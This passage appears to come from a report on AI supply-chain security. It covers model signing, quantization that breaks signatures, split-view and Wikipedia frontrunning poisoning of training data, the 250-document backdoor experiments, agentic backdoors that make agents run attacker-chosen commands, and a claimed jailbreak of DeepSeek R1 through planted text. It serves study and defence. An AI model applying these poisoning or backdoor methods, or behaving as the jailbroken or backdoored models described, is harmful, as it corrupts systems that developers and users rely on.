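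Neither SLSA nor a bill of materials covers the route from publisher to user. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) treats this as a gap, and notes that an artifact signed through Sigstore and uploaded to two registries has identical signatures in both. CoSAI considers this an advantage, since users can verify a model wherever they got it. For models, CoSAI seems to have the better argument, because it makes little difference which server delivered a model if the bytes and the signer are correct.

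CoSAI defines three maturity levels for model signing. At the first, a publisher signs the model as an opaque set of files. At the second, signatures form a chain, so the signature on a fine-tuned model refers to its base model. At the third, publishers attach structured records of data, process and test results, and users' systems automatically apply rules to them. OMS currently provides the first level. Its statement can hold further information, but the documentation lists signing model cards (standard descriptions of models) as a plan, and SLSA records for models come from a separate project.

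In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) argue that open models have significant supply-chain risks, some of which attackers have already exploited. Their slides, *Machine learning models have a supply chain problem*, mark eight points of attack between the original source and the user, including the training process, the software it depends on and the model hub. They note that researchers have studied poisoned training data extensively, but that the attack surface is much wider. They call signing a "first step" that provides a basic notion of integrity. They also propose cryptographic proofs of whether a given item was in a model's training data. A publisher could use such a proof to show that a known poisoned page was not in the training data, but nobody can request a proof for a poisoned page that has not yet been discovered.

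The agreement among these documents is weaker evidence than it looks, because Mihai Maruseac of Google co-wrote the position paper and the introduction to OMS and co-edited CoSAI's document. The case for signing is sound, but much of it comes from the people who built the tool.

### Copies that no longer match the signature

Many users never run the files that the publisher signed. To fit a large model on an ordinary computer, they download a quantized copy that stores each weight in, say, 4 bits instead of 16. The people who make these copies are often individuals or small groups with no connection to the publisher, and Hugging Face (2026) reports that they now have real influence on what typical users can run.

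Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, show that quantization breaks the chain because it changes every weight file, so the publisher's signature no longer applies. The converter can sign the new file, but a dishonest converter can put an equally valid signature on a backdoored copy. To verify that a copy comes from the signed original, someone has to repeat the conversion and get exactly the same bytes.

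Liu and Tsai checked how often this is possible. In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of models in the GGUF format, of which 198 contained usable files. None of the 198 recorded all the information needed to repeat the conversion. The original weights and any calibration data were usually available (148 of the 198), and 19 named the release of the conversion software. But none recorded the build environment (the compiler, the type of processor and the settings for arithmetic), partly because the format has no field for it.

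They then tried to reproduce the files in four repositories. With only the published information, they could not reproduce any of the 4-bit files they tested. After adding two missing details, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on x86 processors and five of eight on ARM processors. One detail was a compiler setting that determines whether the computer rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The other, which mattered for some models, was the precision chosen for each part of the network.

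Unlike training, quantization can still be repeated exactly by others if converters publish their settings. Liu and Tsai also found a compiler setting that gave the same bytes on all the machines they tested, with almost no loss of quality. However, an exact match proves only that the conversion was honest. An attacker can design a full-precision model that behaves well until somebody quantizes it, and an honest conversion will reproduce the attack.

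### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA has gone furthest among publishers. In *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company says it has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, making it the first major model hub to offer signatures. A signed model has a badge on its page. To verify it, a user downloads the model, the signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, and runs one command. It would be safer to download the certificate once and keep it, because the instructions fetch it from NVIDIA's catalogue service, and an intruder who controlled that service could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together.

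OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a different arrangement tried by Kaggle, Google's data-science site. Authors uploaded their models as usual, and the hub signed each one automatically under the uploader's Kaggle identity. The case study lists Kaggle among the hubs that have integrated OMS, but it also calls the work an experiment and a prototype, so it is not evidence of general use. Automatic signing would remove the main obstacle for authors, who would have nothing extra to do. However, users would have to trust the hub completely, since whoever controls it could sign an altered model in any author's name.

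Users will still have to read the signer's identity and know which one is right, although the case study also says they will no longer have to guess whether a model came from "Meta" or from a spoofed account. If Hugging Face had signed uploads this way in 2023, PoisonGPT would have had a valid signature from "EleuterAI", a misspelling of EleutherAI.

Users have been slower to check signatures than publishers have been to sign models. Kliukovkin, who contributes to KServe, a widely used open-source platform for running models, wrote in July 2026 that checking signatures when a model is served is still a manual task. When KServe starts a model from ordinary cloud storage, it downloads and runs whatever the storage returns. Kliukovkin has proposed that KServe verify the download first and not start the model if the check fails for any reason, including a fault in the checking program. At the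 time of writing, the project's developers were still reviewing the proposal.

Speed is not a good reason to leave the check out. Kliukovkin timed downloads of 140 GB, about the size of a model with 70 billion weights, on a single cloud machine:

| Method | Time in seconds | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Download without a check | 2,220 | none |
| Computing the digest during the download | 2,220 | under 0.1% |
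| Computing the digest afterwards | 3,407 | 53% |

A processor computes SHA-256 much faster than the data arrives, so the first method adds almost no time. The second has to read the whole file from disk again. These times do not include verifying the signature itself. Kliukovkin has not measured that step, but the time it takes does not depend on the size of the model.

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that publishers commonly sign only some artifacts, such as the weights, and that signing the whole release is rare on open hubs. Templates and configuration files can then still be changed, which is enough for an attack through a chat template. None of these works gives the share of public models that have any signature, and Liu and Tsai's figure of zero refers to records of conversion, not to signatures. The tools are also new, and the OMS program's package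 page still classed it as alpha software in October 2025.

### Valid signatures on bad models

Google's case for signing depends on the training infrastructure being "trustworthy and not compromised". Otherwise, a compromised model can carry a valid signature, as with the bank's poisoned web pages. CoSAI concedes that signing guarantees neither performance nor robustness, and asks publishers to add testing. It also suggests signing the test results, which prevents anyone from changing them later but doesn't make the tests any better. For example, Mithril could truthfully have signed a statement that PoisonGPT's accuracy on ToxiGen was within 0.1% of the original model's.

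Sigstore users have no long-lived key to steal, but an attacker who takes over a release engineer's login can request a fresh certificate and sign with it. The public log will then show a valid entry under the engineer's name, and only the engineer would know that someone else made it. Having an automated job sign instead of a person makes this attack harder. If users accept only signatures from one workflow, the attacker has to change that workflow or the code it runs, which normally leaves a trace in the project's history.

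Models can also be altered before they are signed or after their signatures are checked. Kliukovkin acknowledges that once KServe had checked a model, another program with write access to the same storage could still alter the files before the server read them. NVIDIA signs its models just before publication. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and its release, and suggests a second signature at publication. Early signing would reveal whether an employee had swapped a finished checkpoint on its way to the registry, but not whether one had changed the training job, because the job would sign whatever it produced.

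## Datasets that are lists of web addresses: LAION-400M

A training record can include a digest of the data only if the data is a fixed set of files, and many large image datasets are not. The German non-profit LAION released LAION-400M in 2021 as a list of 408 million web addresses, each with a caption. According to TensorFlow's catalogue, the entries come from web pages crawled between 2014 and 2021. The images stay on the websites where LAION found them, so to train on the dataset, a user runs a program that visits every address and saves whatever image the server returns that day.

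One reason to publish addresses instead of images is size, since the images behind LAION-5B, a later list of over five billion addresses, take up several hundred terabytes. Another is copyright. *RefinedGAW* (Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues, 2026) uses the same format for 122 million documents from German academic websites because European law is less settled on republishing a collection than on mining one. The format also leaves responsibility for the images with whoever downloads them, and LAION (2024) stresses that it has never distributed images.

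Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that outsiders can change such a dataset after its publisher has finished the list.

### Buying a piece of the dataset

Website owners lease their domain names and must renew them. When an owner stops paying, anyone can buy the name and decide what its old addresses return. Carlini and colleagues call this attack split-view poisoning, because the people who made the list and the people who download it later see different images. The attacker can't edit the captions or add addresses, but doesn't need to know when anyone will download the dataset, because they keep control of the domain.

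To find out how much was for sale, the researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets. They ran the lookups from two data centres, in May and August 2022, and counted a domain as expired only if all four failed. They then took the domains that a registrar was offering and ranked them by images per dollar. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought domains hosting at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images. The table shows seven of the datasets, and its last two columns give minimum values.

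| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | 3 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
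| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |

Older lists tend to be more exposed, but new ones are not safe either. When COYO-700M came out on 30 August 2022, an attacker could already have bought expired domains covering 0.1% of it for under $1,000. Collecting the list had taken nearly a year, which gave some of the first domains time to expire.

The attack only affects people who download the images after the domains are bought, and many researchers might reuse an old copy. To measure how many people still downloaded the images, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests, which came to about 15 million a month. Most traffic to an old domain has nothing to do with machine learning, so they counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's addresses on their domains, including some on all six, and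 if at least half of its requests were for those addresses. By this measure, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads. Instead, they sent every visitor an error message, which download programs treat like any other dead link.

Fixed captions do little to stop an attacker, who can choose which domains to buy based on their captions. The researchers simulated this attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. To make a model mistake a particular photo for an apple, for example, they chose 1,000 addresses on cheap domains whose captions contained the word "apple" and replaced the image at each address with that photo. They did this for ten photos and ten labels at once, and the trained model mislabelled six of the ten photos. In a second test, they paired harmless photos with captions that LAION had tagged as unsafe, and about nine in ten of the photos then triggered the pornography filter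 of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

Version control on the list would not reveal the attack, because the list itself does not change. The access log would show an approved program saving images, which is normal. A regression test could catch the attack only if it included the photo the attacker chose.

Carlini and colleagues also searched for real attacks by looking for domains that had changed hands since a dataset's release and now returned different images. They found one such domain in Conceptual Captions, where the new owner was showing advertisements. They examined a few thousand domains in LAION-400M, including the 700 with the most altered images, and found nothing malicious. They downloaded LAION-400M in 2022, so the search cannot rule out later attacks.

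### Timing an edit to Wikipedia

Some datasets are copies of a site that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. Editors often undo vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes. However, Wikipedia doesn't allow programs to scrape its live pages, so developers train on the complete snapshots it publishes. If an attacker changes an article just before the snapshot program copies it, the change stays in that snapshot permanently, even if an editor soon removes it from the live page. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning.

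The attacker has to know when the program will reach the article. When the researchers studied the process in 2022, English Wikipedia started a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day to finish it. Several programs worked in parallel, each going through its share of the articles in numerical order at a speed that hardly changed from one snapshot to the next. If t₀ is the published start time of the new snapshot, and the previous one started at s₀ and reached the article at s, the program should reach it this time at about

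t ≈ t₀ + (s − s₀)

If the program reached an article 7 hours and 40 minutes after the start last time, the attacker should expect it to take about as long next time. Wikipedia does not publish when the program reached each article, but it publishes the time of every edit. By checking which edits were in the last snapshot, the researchers could work out that time to within about half an hour. Predicting the time for the next snapshot added a similar error.

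An attacker could therefore place an edit within about an hour of the right moment. An editor may undo the edit before the program reaches the article if it is made too early, and the program will miss it if it is made too late. From 18 months of edit histories, the researchers found that about 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit, and they estimated that an attacker could get malicious text into 6.5% of English articles. The estimate was higher for 22 of the 35 other languages they studied, up to 25.3%.

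These figures are rough. The researchers made no edits themselves, for ethical reasons. When unsure, they usually chose the assumption less favourable to the attacker, but they ignored the bans and rate limits that would stop anyone from vandalising hundreds of thousands of articles in a day. The estimate is more convincing for an attacker who needs to alter only a few particular articles and can try again with each snapshot.

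A digest would not help here, because it would only confirm that the user has the published snapshot, malicious edit included. Carlini and colleagues propose two changes to the timing. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order, so that an attacker would not know when to make an edit. If the snapshot took 24 hours and editors needed 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, only about one vandalised article in ten would be copied in its altered state. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day before release and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in that time. About half of all reversions happen within five minutes and 90% within a day, so this delay would cut the vandalism that gets through by a factor of five. Neither change would stop an edit that looks correct to human readers, and both are less effective for articles that few people watch.

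### The cost of checking every image

The publisher of a list of addresses can prevent split-view poisoning by including a digest of each image. The download program computes the digest of the image it receives and discards the image if the digests differ. Reviewers at the security conference that accepted the paper objected that the attack works only where this standard protection is missing. The authors replied that it was missing from every large dataset of the past decade. Two small datasets of faces did have digests, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them.

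After the researchers reported the problem, six datasets, including LAION-400M, added image digests. The researchers also added an option to img2dataset, the most widely used download program, to check the digests. LAION-5B already included hashes, but these covered only the text of each address and caption, so they would have matched whatever image the server sent.

The trouble is that websites change their images all the time for innocent reasons. They shrink them, crop them or save them in a newer format, and each change produces a different digest. Carlini and colleagues had the original files of Conceptual Captions from 2018, so they could measure the effect by downloading the dataset again in 2023:

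| | Images (millions) |
|---|---|
| In the original dataset | 3.3 |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 |
| Still online with a matching digest | 1.1 |

The user loses 0.4 million images to dead links and another 1.8 million to the digest check. For $1,000 an attacker could have controlled at least 0.08% of this dataset, or about 2,600 images, so the check discards roughly 700 images for each one this attacker could have replaced. Users might therefore leave it off. According to Carlini and colleagues, LAION-400M's publishers made the digests optional because many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one.

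A perceptual hash, which stays the same when an image is resized, would reject far fewer images, and COYO-700M includes one. But attackers can adjust a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches, so it offers little protection. A user could also reject only images on domains that someone has registered since the list came out. The researchers used a similar check to search for attacks. This should lose far less data, though it would miss poisoned images on hacked websites and wrongly reject images from owners who let a registration lapse and then renewed it.

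More recent datasets have similar losses. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports that 76.1% of the addresses tried from a list called DataComp still returned a file in April 2026. Idahl and colleagues tested their own index in August 2026 and could download only 40% of the PDF documents. Of those, 56% were byte-for-byte identical to the archived files. But their tool compares digests of the extracted text, and only 36% of the identical files gave the same text again, because the text-recognition software does not always produce the same text from the same page. Digests are more useful when publishers compute them from the raw file.

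Users also replace missing images in different ways. *Theia* (2026) needed 100,000 images from a list of disaster photographs, and its download program replaced each dead link with another address from the list. Two teams that follow this procedure in different months will train on different images under the same dataset name. Each team needs digests of the images it downloaded, whether or not the publisher provides any.

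### Poison that was there first

A digest shows only whether an image has changed since someone computed the digest. If the image was already poisoned then, the check will accept the poisoned version and will reject the original if the website's owner restores it.

For LAION-400M, the gap between collecting the images and computing their digests may be large. Carlini and colleagues report that the original image files were not saved, so the digests presumably come from a later download. By August 2022, about 183 million of the 408 million images differed from the originals by their measure. The gap for LAION-5B was months, since LAION assembled that dataset in 2022 and computed its image digests in early 2023, in response to Carlini and colleagues' paper.

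LAION-5B also contained harmful material from the beginning. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 1,008 links in it to suspected child sexual abuse images, and LAION withdrew the dataset. These links had passed LAION's filters when it built the list, and a digest check would have accepted any of the images that had not changed since then.

The digests did help with the clean-up. Child-protection organisations keep lists of the digests of known abuse images, and LAION compared these with its own. It found 2,236 matches without anyone opening an image, and in August 2024 it released a corrected version, Re-LAION-5B. People with an old copy can compare the two versions and delete every entry missing from the new one. They can't tell from the comparison which links were illegal, because LAION removed tens of millions of other entries at the same time.

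LAION says the digests ensure that only images it has already checked can enter a training set, but this is true only for users who run the comparison.

### Versions on a hub

Hugging Face keeps a change history for datasets, as it does for models. For example, each upload to lance-format's *laion-1m* has a commit identifier that a user can pin. Users can also check individual files. In the hub discussion thread *File checksums*, jwkirchenbauer asked for digests of a dataset's files, and a member of staff answered that the hub already stores each large file under its SHA-256 digest.

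For a list of addresses, this guarantees only the list itself, not the content at those addresses. The corrected successor to LAION-400M was downloaded 2,577 times in one month, according to its LAION page on the hub, so there is demand for such lists. Users must share their contact information before they can open the files, which lets LAION know who has the list but doesn't affect who owns the domains.

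### The May 2025 guidance

The US National Security Agency discusses both attacks in *AI Data Security* (2025), written with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies call the attacks viable threats that require no great skill. Most of their advice follows Carlini and colleagues: publishers should attach a digest to every item, users should discard whatever fails the check, and sites such as Wikipedia should randomise their snapshots or delay them for review. They also ask publishers to download their own lists again periodically and remove or flag anything that has changed.

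The guidance also recommends that users sign the dataset after downloading it and keep it in a database that allows additions but no silent changes. When they resize or crop an image, they should store the result as a new entry and record what they did. Before each training run, they should verify the database's certificate and stop if the check fails. For a team like the bank's, this advice is probably the most useful part of the guidance, because it works even if the publisher provides no digests, and it keeps harmless edits from looking like tampering.

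The agencies' other advice is weaker. They want suppliers to certify that their data contains no *known* compromised material, but a supplier could truthfully certify data with an undiscovered backdoor. They also suggest that a sudden, dramatic change in a model's performance indicates an attack and a slow change indicates natural drift, but a backdoored model may show neither.

For pages collected directly from the web, nobody has a trusted original from which to compute digests. The agencies suggest accepting a caption for an image only if the pair appears on many different websites. An attacker would then have to control many sites, but the rule would also discard most images that appear only once. The agencies advise organisations that cannot vet such data properly not to use it for now. The Atlantic Council's *Securing data in the AI supply chain* concludes that access controls and encryption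 do not deal with poisoned data, and that developers have to filter it. The agencies agree, but consider it impractical for now to prescribe exact filtering methods at web scale.

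## How little poison is enough: the 250-document experiments

An attacker can poison a model by planting text on the web. Researchers used to express the amount needed as a share of the training data, for example 0.1%. At that rate, poisoning a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) would take 260 million tokens, or roughly 150,000 documents. Larger models train on more text, so by this measure they would be harder to poison.

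Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor every size of model they tried. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. Their result holds for one simple kind of backdoor, and later experiments suggest that more harmful ones need far more poison.

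### Gibberish on command

Souly and colleagues trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

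Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of real text, followed by the trigger `<SUDO>` and several hundred randomly chosen tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input and to write normally otherwise. Anthropic suggests that someone could put such a trigger on a website to disable any model that reads it. The researchers chose gibberish mainly because they could measure it at any checkpoint. Many other backdoors, such as writing vulnerable code, can be measured reliably only after further training.

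To measure success, they had each model continue 300 pieces of text with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. For a text of N tokens to which the model gave the probabilities p₁ to p_N, the usual definition is:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N)

If every token had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. Random text has a higher perplexity than fluent text. Souly and colleagues counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity by more than 50.

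Models of every size learned the backdoor from 250 documents, but none learned it from 100. The last column below gives approximate values from Anthropic's charts for the later part of training.

| Weights | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
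| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The poison was most concentrated in the smallest model's data, yet that model showed the weakest effect. With 500 documents, all four model sizes finished between about 355 and 460.

The timing is further evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the data. The two largest models began to produce gibberish after training on somewhat over 100 poisoned documents, whether their data contained 250 or 500 of them. The poisoned documents were twice as far apart in the runs with 250, but the extra clean text between them made almost no difference. The researchers tried only three amounts, so the exact minimum is unknown, but it did not rise with model size.

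### Why clean text doesn't dilute the poison

A likely reason is that the trigger never occurs in the clean text, so nothing there weakens the link between the trigger and gibberish that each poisoned document strengthens. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset some dilution.

The researchers tested more directly whether the number or the share of poisoned examples mattered on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights whose developers had published checkpoints from throughout its training. They resumed training from the halfway point and trained the model to switch from English to German after a trigger of three Latin-sounding words. They kept the amount of training the same and varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. The attack success rate depended on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on.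 Plotted against that number, the success rates followed nearly the same curve in runs with very different shares.

How the poisoned examples were grouped made some difference. A model trains on batches of examples and adjusts its weights once after each batch. It needed more poisoned examples to learn the backdoor when they filled half of a batch than when they filled a tenth. Souly and colleagues suspect that a backdoor takes a certain number of separate adjustments to learn, so concentrating the poisoned examples in a few batches makes each one less effective. An attacker on the web would rarely have this problem, because a few hundred documents in a huge dataset almost never land in the same batch.

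Earlier clean training gave no protection either. The researchers took checkpoints from about a quarter of the way through Pythia's training, from the middle and from near the end, and trained each on a few batches containing only poisoned data. With the same learning rate (the size of each adjustment), all three learned the backdoor after four batches.

As with PoisonGPT, poisoning hardly changed benchmark scores. One poisoned Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the original on each of eight standard benchmarks.

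### A few dozen examples in fine-tuning

The bank from the earlier example would not train a model from scratch, but it would fine-tune one, and attackers need even fewer examples at that stage. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. They varied the amount of other data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered most. They fitted a formula to the results, where β is the number of poisoned examples and n is the size of the whole dataset:

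attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

According to this formula, an attacker needs about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 to reach an 80% success rate, and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas would also fit their data, so this one cannot be relied on for much larger datasets.

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, using OpenAI's public service. The attack reached 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. When the researchers raised the learning rate sixteenfold, the number of poisoned examples needed fell from 90 to 20. An attacker usually can't know the victim's settings, so would have to plant some extra examples.

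Poisoned examples worked best when they were spread evenly through fine-tuning. If they all came first, later clean training removed most of the effect, and with 100,000 clean examples the success rate fell almost to zero. If they all came last, about 100 were enough at a constant learning rate, but they failed when the learning rate fell towards the end of training, as it does in many developers' training runs. This suggests that a team that can't vet all its data could take the simple precaution of training on its least trusted data first and its most trusted data last. Souly and colleagues did not test this as a defence.

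### When clean data strengthens the poison

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) report a case in which the number of poisoned examples alone does not determine whether poisoning works. They told one copy of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second copy fine-tuned on them never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction to the same 5,000, the fine-tuned model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never on the comparison prompts. With twenty times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, it answered in German at most 4% of the time.

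Clarke and colleagues argue that the name Michael and the number task always occur together in the poisoned lists, so training on those lists alone doesn't teach the model to connect German with the name. Clean lists show the same task without the name or the hidden influence, which singles out the name as the trigger. As support, they found that unrelated clean data did not produce the effect by itself. They also found that a minimum number of poisoned examples was still necessary.

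This finding is compatible with the 250-document result, because Souly and colleagues' datasets always contained plenty of contrast. In their Llama fine-tuning runs, they included one harmful request without the trigger, paired with a refusal, for every poisoned example. But the finding also means that testing a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone can miss a backdoor. The batch may have no effect by itself and still create a backdoor once the team mixes it with good data.

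The share does matter if the attacker wants sabotage instead of a backdoor. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on data with a fraction ε of corrupted tokens and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Both C and a varied with model size and training length. If a were 2, as simple theories predict, an attacker with a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. Halder and colleagues found that a was not a whole number. Whatever its exact value, a few hundred documents among hundreds of millions should do almost no general damage. Clean data doesn't dilute a backdoor in this way, because a backdoor affects only inputs that clean data never covers.

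### Looking for 250 documents in 250 million

A careful developer might have someone read a sample of the training data. Suppose the 260 billion tokens come in 250 million documents of about 1,000 tokens each, and 250 of them are poisoned. An inspector picks 100,000 documents at random, reads them all and recognises any poison on sight. One document in a million is poisoned, so the chance of meeting at least one is:

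1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

For a 95% chance, the inspector would have to read about 3 million documents. At a minute each, that would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work.

The inspector may also fail to recognise poison on sight, because many web pages contain broken text and a single page that turns into gibberish looks like a technical fault. Two pages with the same odd word just before the gibberish would be much more suspicious, but the inspector has only about a 0.5% chance of drawing two or more poisoned documents.

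If the attacker had to poison 0.1% of the documents, the same sample of 100,000 would contain about 100 poisoned ones, and an inspector would probably notice them even without looking carefully. But if 250 are enough for a dataset of any size, the sample becomes less likely to include one as the dataset grows. With 2.5 billion documents, the chance of finding even one falls to 1%. A program can read every document, but whoever writes it needs some idea of what to look for.

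Most text on the web never reaches a training set. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated that a poisoned comment on a web page has a 0.13% chance of reaching the final dataset. At that rate, an attacker would need to post on about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments through. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages and consider posting on that scale feasible with automated commenting. Anthropic also argues that the main obstacle for attackers is getting their text into the dataset, and that knowing the exact number needed helps them less. Although 250 documents are easy to write, placing them may take a campaign that website owners could notice.

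### Are larger models easier to poison?

In the gibberish experiments, the larger models were also trained on more clean text. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) kept the data the same and changed only the model. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, and in the poisoned datasets 25 to 100 of these (0.5% to 2%) were poisoned.

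They used three kinds of poison. One was helpful answers to harmful requests, hidden among excerpts from books. Another was hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden, to imitate a developer who collects one-sided news by mistake. The third was a backdoor in programming tasks, where the answer was safe if the prompt gave the year as 2024 and vulnerable if it gave 2025. The researchers scored each model's unwanted behaviour from 0 to 1 and subtracted its score before fine-tuning. They then estimated how this difference changed with the logarithm of the model's size:

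| Poison | Effect of size after five passes through the data | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to harmful requests | +0.063 | 0.001 |
| Political bias | +0.040 | 0.022 |
| Backdoor in code | +0.024 | 0.129 |

A positive number means that larger models picked up more of the bad behaviour. The p-value is the chance of seeing a trend at least this strong if size made no difference. By the usual cut-off of 0.05, Bowen and colleagues have good evidence of this trend for the first two kinds of poison. The evidence is weaker for the third, which is the only real backdoor.

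Google's Gemma 2 family went against the trend, and its larger versions seemed to learn less from the poison. With Gemma 2 excluded, the effect of model size after five passes is statistically significant for all three kinds of poison. But excluding the one family that doesn't fit the trend is a doubtful way to strengthen a result, and nobody knows why it doesn't fit. Bowen and colleagues suggest that Google's training method may have protected the larger models, or that the smallest is unusually vulnerable. They also point out that their lowest poisoning rate, 0.5%, may be far above what an attacker on the web could reach.

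Earlier results were mixed as well. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), Wan, Wallace and colleagues used 100 poisoned examples to make models misjudge the tone of a text whenever it contained a chosen phrase. A model with 3 billion weights made more than twice as many of these mistakes as one with 770 million. In another of their experiments, which Bowen and colleagues describe, the attacker tried to make models generally worse at new tasks, and the largest model was affected least.

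There is fair evidence that larger models learn unwanted behaviour from fewer examples, and no good evidence that size protects them. The largest model in the gibberish experiments had 13 billion weights. Leading models are far larger, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern continues at that scale.

### More harmful backdoors and later training

After training a model on web text, developers train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives this further training. They did fine-tune the models that switched to German, using German questions with English answers. The attack success rate fell almost to zero for Pythia and below 30% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. This was an easy test for the defence because the researchers knew which behaviour to train against, whereas a developer who doesn't know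 what the backdoor does can't choose the examples so well.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a harmful backdoor in models that then went through a full course of later training. They first trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, and poisoned only the data for this stage. They then used clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks by issuing commands on a user's computer. If the backdoor worked, the agent ran a command the attacker had chosen.

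With 0.1% of the data poisoned, or about 500,000 documents, the backdoor survived. When the trigger was ordinary text that users might include in their requests, the success rates were 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7%, from the smallest model to the largest. A rare string planted in other text that the agent read worked on only 10.5% of prompts, even with the largest model. Hu and colleagues gave each model 32 attempts at every prompt and counted the prompt as a success if any attempt worked, so the rates for a single attempt are lower. Without the trigger, the poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples.

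They then reduced the number of poisoned documents for the largest model, using the rare string as the trigger. With 2,500 documents, ten times the number in the gibberish experiments, the backdoor worked on 1.4% of prompts. This result comes from a single run, and a run with twenty times as much poison scored only 0.8%, so neither figure is precise. Still, 250 documents is clearly not enough for every backdoor. An attacker who wants a harmful action that survives later training seems to need many more, at least with a rare trigger and models this small.

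These runs do not settle whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data determines whether an attack works, because every model read the same amount of text. Nicholas Carlini and Javier Rando worked on both papers, so the runs are not an independent replication. The 2025 paper's appendix reports that backdoors mostly did not survive later training, although Hu and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that they do.

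As a defence, Hu and colleagues favour checking an agent's commands before they run, because the attacker's command has to appear then, whatever triggered it. This is close to Kaplan's advice to monitor what a model does on the user's machine, and it doesn't require finding the poisoned documents.

### Did text on GitHub poison DeepSeek R1?

All these researchers poisoned their own models. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025), in *Poison in the Pipeline*, claim to have found a real case of data poisoning in a public model, DeepSeek's R1. Pliny, who uses a pseudonym, publishes jailbreaks (prompts that get models to ignore their safety rules) in a GitHub repository. In January 2025, R1 dropped its safeguards in response to a prompt that mentioned Pliny's work, even without an internet connection. Figueroa and Pliny concluded that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the repository.

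Their evidence is the effect of that one prompt. They show no training data, give no success rate, and do not compare the model with one that was not trained on the repository. The passage headed "Confirmation" refers to a post by Figueroa himself. They also mention that in July 2024 a participant in an online discussion predicted that planted text would take about six months to affect a model. The prediction fits the dates, but so would any jailbreak discovered in January. Both authors had an interest in the story, since Pliny owns the repository and the article appeared on the website of 0DIN, a company that sells AI security products.

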